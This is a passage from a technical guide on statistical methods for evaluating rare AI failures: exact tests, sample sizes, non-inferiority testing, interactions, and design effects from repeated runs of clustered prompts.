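When failures are rare and both arms have the same number of trials, the probability that a given failure came from the tested condition is ½ if the condition has no effect, ⅔ if it doubles the failure rate and 10/11 if it multiplies the rate by ten. This probability doesn't depend on the base rate, p0, so the evaluator needs p0 to plan the experiment but not to analyse it. Cousins and colleagues trace the test based on this probability to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski.

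A test for any effect uses a probability of ½, as in the earlier coin-toss comparison, and needs at least six failures to reach significance. With more failures, a less extreme split can be significant.

| Total failures | Least uneven significant split | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | – |
| 9 | 8 to 1 | 8 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 3 |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 1.9 |
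| 74 | 46 to 28 | 1.6 |

In an experiment with 20 failures, an increase is therefore significant only if the observed ratio is at least 3, whatever the true ratio is. This exaggerates published effects, as a later section explains.

The exact test keeps false alarms at or below the chosen level, and usually well below it, because counts are whole numbers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2011) measured this in *Statistical methods on detecting differentially expressed genes for RNA-seq data*, using simulated gene counts with 10,000 runs per setting and a nominal false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When both conditions had a mean count of 5, the exact test raised false alarms in 0.02% of runs. Fisher's exact test, which also uses the number of passes, gave almost identical results throughout.

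Chen and colleagues recommend a different test, which divides the log ratio by a standard error calculated as if the two rates were equal. It detected a rise in the mean from 5 to 25 in 81% of runs, against 65% for the exact test. But when both means were 5, it raised false alarms in 1.85% of runs instead of the nominal 0.1%, so much of its apparent advantage comes from a looser threshold. Most of the excess probably comes from runs in which exactly one of the two counts is zero, which makes the log ratio infinite. This happens in about 1.3% of runs at that mean. The false-alarm rate was lower at higher means, but still above nominal, at 0.41% for a mean of 10 and 0.19% for a mean of 30.

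The mid-P method makes the exact test less conservative by counting only half the probability of the observed split, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. Five failures against none then have a two-sided probability of 3.1% instead of 6.25% and become significant. The method doesn't guarantee that the false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit, but Cousins and colleagues found that its intervals for a ratio of Poisson means had excellent coverage when averaged over the totals that an experiment might produce. The exact test is the better choice for an evaluator who has to defend a claim against a sceptic, while mid-P is reasonable for screening many conditions for follow-up.

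### Where the large-sample formula breaks down

For R = 10, the formula gives 1.6/p0 trials per condition, so the reference condition should produce 1.6 failures on average. In about 20% of experiments it will produce none, which makes the observed log ratio infinite, so a normal distribution cannot describe the estimate.

The evaluator can check the design by calculating the power of the exact test. For each possible number of reference failures, the evaluator finds the smallest number of failures in the tested condition that would be significant. This threshold is 12 when there are three reference failures, for example. The evaluator then multiplies the Poisson probability of each reference count by the probability that the tested condition reaches the matching threshold, and adds the products to get the power. For R = 10 and 1.63/p0 trials, the expected number of failures is 1.63 in the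 reference condition and 16.3 in the tested condition, and the power is 95%. The formula therefore gives about 50% more trials than 80% power requires.

The table compares the formula with this exact calculation. It also includes a second large-sample formula, for a test of the difference between the rates instead of the log ratio. This second formula is n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (1 + R) / (p0 (R − 1)²), adapted from the one Bofill Roig and Gómez Melis give for unpooled variances to suit rare failures and a two-sided test.

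| Ratio R | Log-ratio formula | Exact power at that number | Difference formula | Trials for 80% power with the exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 80/p0 | 79% | 78/p0 | 82/p0 |
| 2 | 24.5/p0 | 79% | 23.5/p0 | 25/p0 |
| 3 | 8.7/p0 | 81% | 7.8/p0 | 8.4/p0 |
| 5 | 3.6/p0 | 87% | 2.9/p0 | 3.1/p0 |
| 10 | 1.6/p0 | 95% | 1.1/p0 | 1.1/p0 |

For ratios up to 3, the log-ratio formula is accurate to within about 3%. For larger ratios, it overestimates the number of trials needed, and the difference formula is more accurate. If the two formulas disagree by more than about 10%, the evaluator should do the exact calculation.

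Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 2,000 repetitions per design. Their formula for the standard error was accurate for small and moderate effects but overstated the true variation by up to 1.8 times for very large ones, so those designs had more power than planned. For small studies, they recommend recalculating the sample size after adding half an event to each expected count, and requiring at least ten expected events overall. They tested the formula with few events but never with an overall event rate below 5%, so they did not test the very low rates considered here. Zhong and both colleagues work for the company that sponsored the study.

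Simulation gives the same answer as the exact calculation and adapts more easily to complicated designs. The evaluator draws two failure counts from binomial distributions with rates p0 and Rp0, applies the test planned for the real data, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The share of significant results estimates the power with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. This takes seconds because no model has to run. *Patient recruitment forecasting in clinical trials using time-dependent Poisson-gamma model* (2024) uses simulation this way to evaluate the power of the conditional Poisson test.

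If the sample is only just large enough for the expected counts to differ significantly, the test will detect the difference only about half the time. For example, with 14,000 trials per condition and a failure rate that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected counts are 14 and 28, which is just significant. Actual counts vary around these values, so the observed difference is often too small to be significant.

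### No failures in one condition

If the reference condition has no failures, the observed ratio is infinite and the estimated variance, 1/k₁ + 1/k₀, is undefined. The data can still put a lower limit on the ratio. With six failures in the tested condition and none in the reference, the exact 95% interval for the share of failures that fall in the tested condition is 54% to 100%. Since that share is R/(1 + R), the interval for R is 1.18 to infinity. The six failures show that the condition raises the failure rate, but not whether the increase is a fifth or a thousandfold.

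A common alternative adds 0.5 to both counts before calculating the ratio and its standard error. Cousins and colleagues report that two earlier comparisons of methods favoured this adjustment. For six failures against none, it gives an estimated ratio of 13, with a 95% interval from 0.73 to about 230. That interval includes 1, even though the difference is significant under the exact test. The estimate also depends heavily on the added constant, and adding 0.1 instead of 0.5 would raise it to 61. When either count is zero, it is therefore better to report the exact limit than a ratio.

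If neither condition has any failures, the interval for the ratio runs from zero to infinity. The experiment still puts an upper bound on each rate (see the previous section), but it provides no information about their ratio. Cousins and colleagues argue that such experiments shouldn't count when researchers assess a method's coverage, because nobody would report a ratio from them.

A design with a fixed number of trials always risks this outcome if the failure rate is low enough. *Estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2025) therefore uses sampling that continues until enough failures have occurred. A later section covers this approach.

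### Dividing the trials between conditions

An estimate of a ratio is slightly more precise when the condition with the lower failure rate gets more trials than the other. For a fixed total, *Quantifying Treatment Effects* (2024) minimizes the variance of the estimated ratio by making each condition's number of trials proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean. For a rare failure with rate p, that quantity is about 1/√p, so if one rate is R times the other, the condition with the lower rate should get about √R times as many trials. For a doubling, about 59% of the trials go to the reference condition.

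Using the best split of trials instead of an equal one saves few trials unless the ratio of the failure rates, R, is large. *How Wrong Can a Rank-Based Sample-Size Calculation Be?* (2026) gives the number of trials an equal split needs, relative to the best split, as 2(1 + r²)/(1 + r)², where r is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Here r is √R, so an equal split needs 3% more trials for R = 2, 11% more for R = 4 and 27% more for R = 10.

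Another reason to split trials equally is that the best split depends on whether the test is for a difference or a ratio. *Revisiting Optimal Allocations for Binary Responses* (2025) describes the best split for testing a difference between two rates, which gives more trials to the condition with the higher variance. When failures are rare, that is the condition with the higher failure rate, whereas the rule for ratios gives more trials to the condition with the lower rate. An equal split is between the two and loses little by either standard. It also protects an evaluator who has guessed wrongly about which condition fails more often.

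The tested condition can need far fewer trials when reference trials are easy to run or already exist. If earlier data give p0 almost exactly, the term 1/(np0) drops out of the variance, and the tested condition needs only 1/(1 + R) of the trials it would need in an equal-split design. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% then takes about 8,200 new trials instead of 24,500 in each condition. This works only if the old trials used the same system, inputs, sampling settings and grader. Otherwise, the observed ratio also includes the effect of whatever changed.

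The exact test still works with unequal numbers of trials. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives the probability that a failure falls in the tested condition as R/(R + g), where g is the number of reference trials divided by the number in the tested condition. With three times as many reference trials and no effect (R = 1), that probability is ¼. Three failures, all in the tested condition, are then enough for significance, because (¼)³ is 1.6%, or 3.1% after doubling for a two-sided test. A reduction becomes harder to detect, because significance then requires at least 13 failures, all in the reference condition.

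### Showing that a ratio is below a limit

To show that a condition doesn't raise the failure rate much, a developer has to choose a limit M in advance and test whether the data rule out failure-rate ratios of M or more. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test. A non-significant result in an ordinary test for a difference isn't enough, because a small experiment will usually produce one whether or not the condition raises the failure rate.

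The distance that matters is now the one between ln M and the true log ratio, so the number of trials per condition becomes

n = (z_α + z_β)² (1 + 1/R) / (p0 (ln(M/R))²)

The test is one-sided, so z_α is 1.645 at the 5% level, and the first factor is 6.18 at 80% power. *Sample size for comparing negative binomial rates in noninferiority and equivalence trials* (2017) uses a formula with the same denominator for counts that vary more than Poisson counts. In its simulations, power was within 1% of the target in nearly all cases.

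| Limit M | True ratio R | Trials per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 10/p0 |
| 2 | 1 | 26/p0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 43/p0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 124/p0 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 75/p0 |

Ruling out a doubling takes about as many trials as detecting one if the condition has no effect, but far more if it has a small effect. At a base rate of 0.1% and a true ratio of 1.5, the developer needs about 124,000 trials per condition.

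The exact version compares the observed split with a binomial probability of M/(1 + M) instead of ½. For a limit of 2, that probability is ⅔. If the true ratio were 2, 15 or fewer of 30 failures would occur in the tested condition only about 4% of the time, so a split of 15 to 15 rules out a doubling at the 5% level.

The best way to divide trials between the groups also changes. *Imbalanced Randomization in Clinical Trials* (Chandereng, Wei and Chappell, 2018) analyses a test that compares one group's rate with M times the other's. Multiplying a rate by M also multiplies its uncertainty by M, so the group whose rate is multiplied should be larger. If the condition has no effect and the limit M is 2, the reference group should have twice as many trials as the other group. An equal split needs 11% more trials in total for the same precision.

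They also describe a large medical trial of this kind, which shows how many patients may be needed when events are rare. The researchers wanted to show that unblocking heart arteries in hospitals without on-site heart surgery raised the six-week death rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. They expected a death rate of 0.8%, so this limit meant a ratio of 1.5. The trial enrolled 18,867 patients, with three in the group without on-site surgery for every one in the other, to give surgeons enough practice. The best split would have been 1.22 to 1, and the 3-to-1 split lost 21% in efficiency.

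### Several conditions at once

Evaluators often compare several conditions, such as a deadline, a threat and a promised reward, with a single reference. Every comparison uses the reference trials, so the reference should get more trials than any one condition. Chandereng and colleagues show that when all the groups have the same variance, the reference should have √c times as many trials as each of the c conditions. With four conditions it should have twice as many, and giving every group the same number takes 11% more trials in total for the same precision. If each condition is expected to multiply a rare failure rate by R and the rates are compared on the log scale, their formula for unequal variances gives the reference √(cR) times as many trials as each condition.

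Testing more conditions also raises the chance of a false alarm. If no condition has any effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises z_α/2 and therefore the number of trials needed.

| Conditions tested | Level for each test | Extra trials per condition | Trials per condition for R = 2 | Fewest failures that can be significant |
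|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | – | 24.5/p0 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.25% | 42% | 35/p0 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 70% | 42/p0 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 90% | 47/p0 | 10 |

Testing ten conditions instead of one requires ten times as many tested groups, while the correction makes each group only 70% larger. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025) reports a similar increase in a simulated experiment with yes-or-no outcomes. Detecting two main effects and their interaction took 720 observations when each test had its own 5% error rate, and 1,056 when that rate applied to the whole set of tests.

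### Interactions

Two conditions interact when the effect of one depends on the other. On the log scale, this means that the ratio of failure rates with and without a deadline changes when, say, the prompt also contains a threat. To measure the interaction, the evaluator runs all four combinations and compares that ratio between prompts with the threat and prompts without it.

Suppose the log rate in each of the four groups has the same variance, v. The interaction is the difference between two log ratios, so it combines the errors of all four groups and has variance 4v. The main effect of the deadline is the average of the same two log ratios, and averaging divides the variance by four, to v. An interaction therefore takes four times as many trials to detect as a main effect of the same size on the log scale. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical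 interactions* (2026), a review of the medical literature, quotes the statistician Byar as giving the same factor of four, and a factor of sixteen when three conditions interact.

Interactions are also often smaller than main effects. The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes that a typical interaction is half as large as the main effect. Halving the effect quadruples the number of trials again, for a total factor of 16. A design with 80% power for the main effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half that size. The half-size assumption is a rule of thumb, and a planner who has a specific interaction in mind should use its expected size instead.

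The blog Data Colada gives an example in which a first study has two groups and 80% power to detect an effect. A second study keeps the same number of people per group and adds a factor that removes the effect entirely, which is the largest interaction possible without reversing the effect. The second study has only 51% power to detect that interaction. If the factor removes only 70% of the effect, the second study needs four times as many people per group to match the first study's power, so if the first study had 100 people, the second needs 800. Data Colada also warns against the common mistake of inferring an interaction because an effect is significant in one group and not in another. An evaluator would make this mistake by concluding that a deadline affects one model more than another because only the first result was significant.

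Whether the effects of two conditions multiply or add is itself a question about an interaction. Take a base rate of 0.1% and two conditions that each double it. If their effects multiply, the rate under both is 0.4%, and if the increases add, it is 0.3%. The ratio between these predictions is only 0.75. With expected failure counts in proportion to 1, 2, 2 and 3, the variance of the interaction is (1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓)/(np0), and the number of trials per combination is

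7.85 × 2.33 / (p0 × (ln 0.75)²) ≈ 221/p0

At p0 = 0.1%, this is about 221,000 trials for each of the four combinations and 885,000 in all, or 18 times as many as it takes to detect one doubling. Conditions with stronger effects require far fewer trials. If each condition multiplies the rate by five, the two predictions are 25 and 9 times the base rate, and distinguishing them takes about 11/p0 trials per combination.

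## Repeated trials on the same prompts and the design effect

Writing a new prompt usually takes more work than rerunning an old one, so evaluators often reach large numbers of trials by running a few prompts many times. The sample sizes in the previous sections assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one prompt aren't independent, because a prompt that has failed once is more likely than most to fail again. As a result, 3,000 trials on 30 prompts provide much less information about new prompts than 3,000 trials on 3,000 prompts.

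### Deriving the design effect

Suppose an evaluator draws J prompts at random and runs each one m times. Prompt i has its own failure probability p_i, and the average of p_i over all possible prompts is the failure rate p. A single trial has variance p(1 − p), which splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

Here E means the average over prompts. Var(p_i) comes from differences between prompts, and the other part comes from randomness between runs of the same prompt. The intra-cluster correlation is the share that comes from differences between prompts:

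ρ = Var(p_i) / (p(1 − p))

Averaging m runs of a prompt divides the run-to-run part by m but leaves Var(p_i) as it was. Averaging over J prompts then divides everything by J, so the variance of the estimated failure rate is

(p(1 − p)/J) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m) = (p(1 − p)/(Jm)) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the Jm trials were independent, the variance would be p(1 − p)/(Jm). The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by this factor. It approaches J/ρ as m grows, so each prompt adds at most 1/ρ to the effective sample size, however many times it is run.

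| Runs of one prompt | Worth at ρ = 0.01 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 | Worth at ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 trials | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 17 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.31 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10 | 3.3 | 1.33 |

The ceiling applies when the evaluator wants to estimate the failure rate for a wider population of prompts. If the evaluator only wants the failure rate on these J prompts, differences between them add no uncertainty. The variance is then about p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/(Jm), and additional runs keep reducing it toward zero.

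### Intra-cluster correlation for rare failures

When failures are rare, ρ is approximately the probability that a prompt which failed once will fail again when rerun. The exact probability is E[p_i²]/p, which equals p + ρ(1 − p). An evaluator can therefore estimate ρ by running every prompt once and rerunning the ones that failed.

Suppose one prompt in 100 fails with probability 0.1 on each run and the rest never fail. The overall failure rate p is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but a prompt that has failed once has a 10% chance of failing on each further run. The variance of the prompts' failure probabilities is 0.01 × 0.1² − 0.001² = 0.000099, and dividing it by p(1 − p) = 0.000999 gives a ρ of about 0.099.

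If an evaluator runs 30 prompts 100 times each, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that none of the prompts can cause a failure. If one can, its 100 runs will almost certainly include a failure. The evaluator therefore sees no failures in the 3,000 trials 74% of the time, compared with 5% if the trials were independent. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% would usually pass a test that seems to rule out any rate above 0.1%.

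The table shows the smallest tests that this system would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The last column shows the total cost in runs, assuming that writing a new prompt costs as much as ten runs.

| Runs per prompt | Prompts needed | Trials | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 | 32,945 |
| 5 | 731 | 3,655 | 10,965 |
| 10 | 459 | 4,590 | 9,180 |
| 20 | 340 | 6,800 | 10,200 |
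| 100 | 299 | 29,900 | 32,890 |

With 100 runs per prompt, the test needs 299 prompts, which is also the number of independent clean trials needed to rule out a rate of 1%. The test is now in effect a search for a type of prompt that makes up 1% of the population. Each prompt counts as one trial in that search, so more runs per prompt can't reduce the number of prompts below 299.

### Upper bounds and the beta-binomial model

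A quick correction to the rule of three is to divide 3 by the effective sample size instead of the number of trials. In the example, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.099 = 10.8, so 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 277 independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate becomes 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

This bound is only a rough guide. The design effect describes the variance of the estimate, but the probability of seeing no failures depends on the whole distribution of p_i, so two populations with the same p and ρ can have different chances of passing. If the p_i followed a beta distribution with p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.099, a test of 30 prompts with 100 runs each would produce no failures 50% of the time instead of 74%.

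The beta-binomial model calculates this chance directly. It assumes that the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which correspond to p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that one prompt passes all m of its runs is

(b/(a + b)) × ((b + 1)/(a + b + 1)) × … × ((b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1))

The factors increase towards 1 because each pass makes it more likely that this prompt rarely fails. Raising the product to the power J gives the probability that the whole test has no failures. To get an upper bound on p, the evaluator fixes ρ and finds the value at which that probability is 5%.

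The table compares several 95% upper bounds after 30 prompts have each passed 100 runs.

| Assumption | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 trials are independent | 0.10% |
| Beta distribution, ρ = 0.099 | 0.43% |
| Some prompts never fail and the others share one failure probability, ρ = 0.099 | 1.03% |
| Rule of three with the effective sample size, ρ = 0.099 | 1.08% |
| No assumption about ρ | 9.5% |

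For a given p and ρ, the chance of finding no failures is highest when some prompts never fail and the others all share one failure probability. The effective sample size therefore gives a bound that is about right for this worst case and too cautious for other distributions. The beta-binomial bound is tighter, but it is guaranteed only if the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. If the true distribution is the worst case and the true rate is just above 0.43%, the test has about a 28% chance of finding no failures, rather than 5%.

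The choice of ρ matters even more. With ρ = 0.3 instead of 0.099, the effective sample size falls to 98 and the corrected rule of three gives 3.1%. The evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every prompt has the same perfect record. The evaluator has to take ρ from an earlier version of the system or a similar test, or count each prompt as a single trial. Counting each prompt once gives the 9.5% in the table and is valid for any ρ, because the worst case is a population in which some prompts always fail.

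When some trials do fail, the evaluator can estimate a and b from the number of failures on each prompt. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian version of the model for clustered questions, with a uniform prior on the average success rate and an exponential prior on a + b. The exponential prior puts a 63% probability on ρ above ½. When few or no trials fail, the prior largely determines the result, so someone testing for rare failures should choose it deliberately.

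Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested how well the beta shape fits real results on 99 coding problems. They estimated a and b on half of the problems and predicted the share of the other half that a model would solve on all five attempts. Averaged over 50 random splits, the prediction was off by 1.6 percentage points. On a single split it was off by about 8 points, no better than assuming that this share was the same in both halves. The models solved between 31% and 87% of the problems on average, so the check supports the beta shape in the middle of the range but does not test it for failure rates near 1 in 1,000.

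### The effect on comparisons

Clustering also raises the number of trials needed to compare two conditions. If each condition has its own prompts and ρ is the same in both, the evaluator multiplies the earlier sample sizes by the design effect. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% took 24,500 independent trials per condition. With ρ = 0.099, it takes about 46,400 trials per condition at ten runs per prompt (4,640 prompts) and about 265,000 at 100 runs per prompt (2,650 prompts). However many times each prompt is run, the evaluator needs at least about 2,430 prompts per condition.

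Ignoring clustering also produces false alarms. Six failures in one condition and none in the other are just significant under the exact test, which treats them as six independent coin tosses. If all six come from a single prompt, they are more like one toss, because that prompt could just as easily have been drawn for the other condition. In a large experiment with a design effect of 10.8, the calculated standard error is too small by a factor of 3.3, so a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 55% of the time. Running the same prompts in both conditions avoids much of this problem, as the next section explains.

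### Dividing a budget between prompts and runs

Suppose a new prompt costs c_p, each run costs c_r, and the total budget is J(c_p + m c_r). Substituting the J that this budget allows into the variance and minimizing over m gives

m = √((c_p/c_r) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a new prompt costs as much as ten runs and ρ is 0.099, the best number of runs per prompt is about 9.5. The formula minimizes variance, but the cheapest zero-failure test in the earlier table also uses ten runs per prompt. If a new prompt costs as much as 100 runs, the formula gives 30 runs per prompt at ρ = 0.099 and ten at ρ = 0.5. If new prompts are free, each should get a single run.

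Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give an example with a budget of 400 runs and five times as much variance between questions as within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. They also recommend a confidence interval that treats all the runs as independent, which contradicts their variance calculation and would hide this difference.

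The choice of m doesn't have to be exactly optimal. Zhou and colleagues derived the same rule and estimated that five runs per problem are optimal for their coding test when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. Compared with the best m, using five runs would widen the confidence interval by only 1.3% if problems were really ten times more expensive, and by 9% if they were ten times cheaper. In this example, running each problem too often therefore widens the interval more than running it too rarely, although the evaluator needs at least two runs of some problems to estimate ρ.

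The evaluator can also use the results of early runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measures how often repeated runs of the same task disagree and reports narrower intervals when disagreement is rare. With 1,100 outputs per model on a coding benchmark, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%.

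### Clustered standard errors

Prompts can also be related to each other. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and safety tests often build many prompts from one scenario. Miller brought clustered standard errors, a standard tool in the social sciences, into the evaluation of language models to deal with this. If s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score, the formula is

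SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum covers all pairs of different questions in the same cluster, with each pair counted in both orders. A pair adds to the variance when both scores are above average or both are below. If scores within a cluster are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. The formula doesn't require a separate estimate of ρ or clusters of equal size.

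Miller calculated clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H are reading tests, and MGSM has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered error to the unclustered error.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
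| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | 1,030 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 710 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its effective sample size is about a third as large.

Miller also works out how much extra runs reduce the variance when the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. With K runs per question, the variance of the average score is (1 + 2/K)/3 times its single-run value. Two runs cut the variance by a third, four by a half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller therefore advises averaging the runs of each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages, instead of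 pooling all the runs.

### Measured correlations

Several recent studies have measured ρ for repeated runs. Most tested whether models could solve tasks, but ρ is the same whether the evaluator counts successes or failures.

Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their models 64 times per question. On GAIA, a test of assistants that use tools, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, and on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71. The lowest value came from the hardest GAIA questions, for a model that answered 6.6% of them correctly. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a ρ of 0.78 for a Claude Sonnet model on 87 agent tasks, with a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them.

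Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of their coding problems. For the 14 models with comparable settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. On average, about 80% of the problems had either five passes or five failures. Compared with a single run per problem, unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Pooling the runs as if they were independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set of 99 problems. The models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably lower ρ by making runs of the same problem vary more.

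These values may not apply to rare failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, from harmful requests run repeatedly on two small open models. In one experiment, a Qwen model with a safety instruction ran 25 times on each of 313 prompts. It failed on 46 of the 7,825 runs, and all 46 failures came from six prompts. If the failures were split as evenly as possible among those six, ρ would be about 0.27, and a less even split would make it higher. The 7,825 runs were therefore worth at most about 1,000 independent trials.

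In a larger experiment, Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts on a Gemma model 5 times each and then, separately, 150 times each. The failure rate was 0.63% both times, but the number of prompts that failed at least once rose from 84 to 290. A beta-binomial model matched to the five-run results has a ρ of about 0.48. With that ρ, increasing the runs per prompt from 5 to 150 lowers the standard error of the failure rate only from 0.080 to 0.073 percentage points. The roughly 825,000 additional runs found more prompts that can fail but barely improved the estimate of the overall rate. The model predicts only about 210 failing prompts after 150 runs, compared with the 290 observed, so the beta distribution may miss some prompts that fail very rarely.

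*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) ran 90 prompts up to 100 times each and modelled the runs as independent trials. Broadwater warns that the uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic if runs are correlated, and mentions shared model state and server effects as possible causes. Differences between the prompts are a more obvious cause, and they remain even without server effects. Broadwater also found that estimates improved little after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, which is what the design effect predicts for moderate values of ρ. At ρ = 0.1, for example, 50 runs of a prompt give as much information as 8.5 independent trials, and unlimited runs would give only as much as ten.

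Repeated trials are more valuable when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that the noise between runs in such comparisons usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions.

### Prompts within templates

Evaluators often generate prompts from templates, for example by changing the names and numbers in a scenario. Runs then belong to prompts, and prompts belong to templates. Let ρ_p be the correlation between two runs of the same prompt, and ρ_t the correlation between runs of two different prompts from one template. With V prompts per template and m runs per prompt, each run shares its prompt with m − 1 others and shares only its template with another m(V − 1). The design effect is therefore

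1 + (m − 1)ρ_p + m(V − 1)ρ_t

Suppose an evaluation has 30 templates, ten prompts per template and ten runs per prompt, with ρ_p = 0.1 and ρ_t = 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 0.9 + 4.5 = 6.4, so the 3,000 trials are worth about 470 independent ones. An evaluator who accounted for repeated runs but ignored the templates would calculate an effective sample size of about 1,580. Adding runs or prompts can't raise the effective sample size above 1/ρ_t per template, which is 20 here. Evaluators should therefore cluster standard errors at the highest level they sampled, in this case the template.

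Broadwater and Broadwater's results suggest that even prompts without a common template can fail together. Among prompts that passed their first five runs on the Qwen model, the 10% most similar in meaning to prompts that had failed were 2.4 times as likely as average to fail in the longer test. The figure for the Gemma model was 1.7.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested whether the design effect can predict an evaluation's precision before it is run. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems generated from templates. When Qiu repeatedly drew one problem from each of 100 templates, the standard deviation of a model's average score was 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Differences between templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance.

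To check the prediction, Qiu estimated the variances from templates based on 15 original questions and compared the result with draws from templates based on the other 85. The measured standard deviation increased by a factor of 3.52, while the simple formula, √(1 + 9 × 0.74), predicted 2.77. Most of the error arose because the comparison sample used a large share of the available templates. When an evaluator draws t of T available templates without replacement, the variance between templates shrinks by a factor of 1 − t/T, since a sample of nearly all the templates can hardly differ from the full set. With this correction, the formula predicted 3.49. These figures are medians over 20 random splits, and individual predictions were wrong by up to 16%.

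The correction is appropriate for predicting a score on a fixed benchmark. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new templates should leave it out, because the benchmark's templates are then only a sample.

Qiu's other main test used SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. For tasks from the same project, ρ was only about 0.04, but the standard deviation still rose from 7.1 points with 40 tasks drawn at random to 9.0 points with 20 tasks from each of two projects. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical increase for 119 others to within 3%, and results from just three were almost as accurate. Developers who test many versions of a system can therefore plan with data they already have. Individual systems can differ a good deal, though, so developers should estimate ρ again from each new system's results.

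### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few clusters, because the estimate of the variance between clusters is then poor and usually too low. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both clustered and ordinary normal intervals were too narrow in small samples.

Qiu measured the same problem with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates or projects. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. For programming tasks, coverage was 91% with eight projects, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one, because a single project gives no information about differences between projects. When Qiu instead took ρ from earlier data and widened the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect, coverage returned to between 93% and 98% for scores based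 on each task's average success rate. With ten templates, the same method had only 76% coverage for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Intervals for the number of prompts that fail at least once in many runs will probably have similarly low coverage.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* offers another correction, which multiplies the effective sample size by (1.96/t)², where t is the matching value from Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom and J is the number of clusters. This factor is 0.92 for 30 clusters, 0.75 for ten and 0.50 for five. In the paper's simulations, between 5 and 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, ρ was about 0.1, and the classifier was right 90% of the time. Intervals that ignored the clusters contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised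 coverage to 93.0%, and adding the correction raised it to 94.7%.

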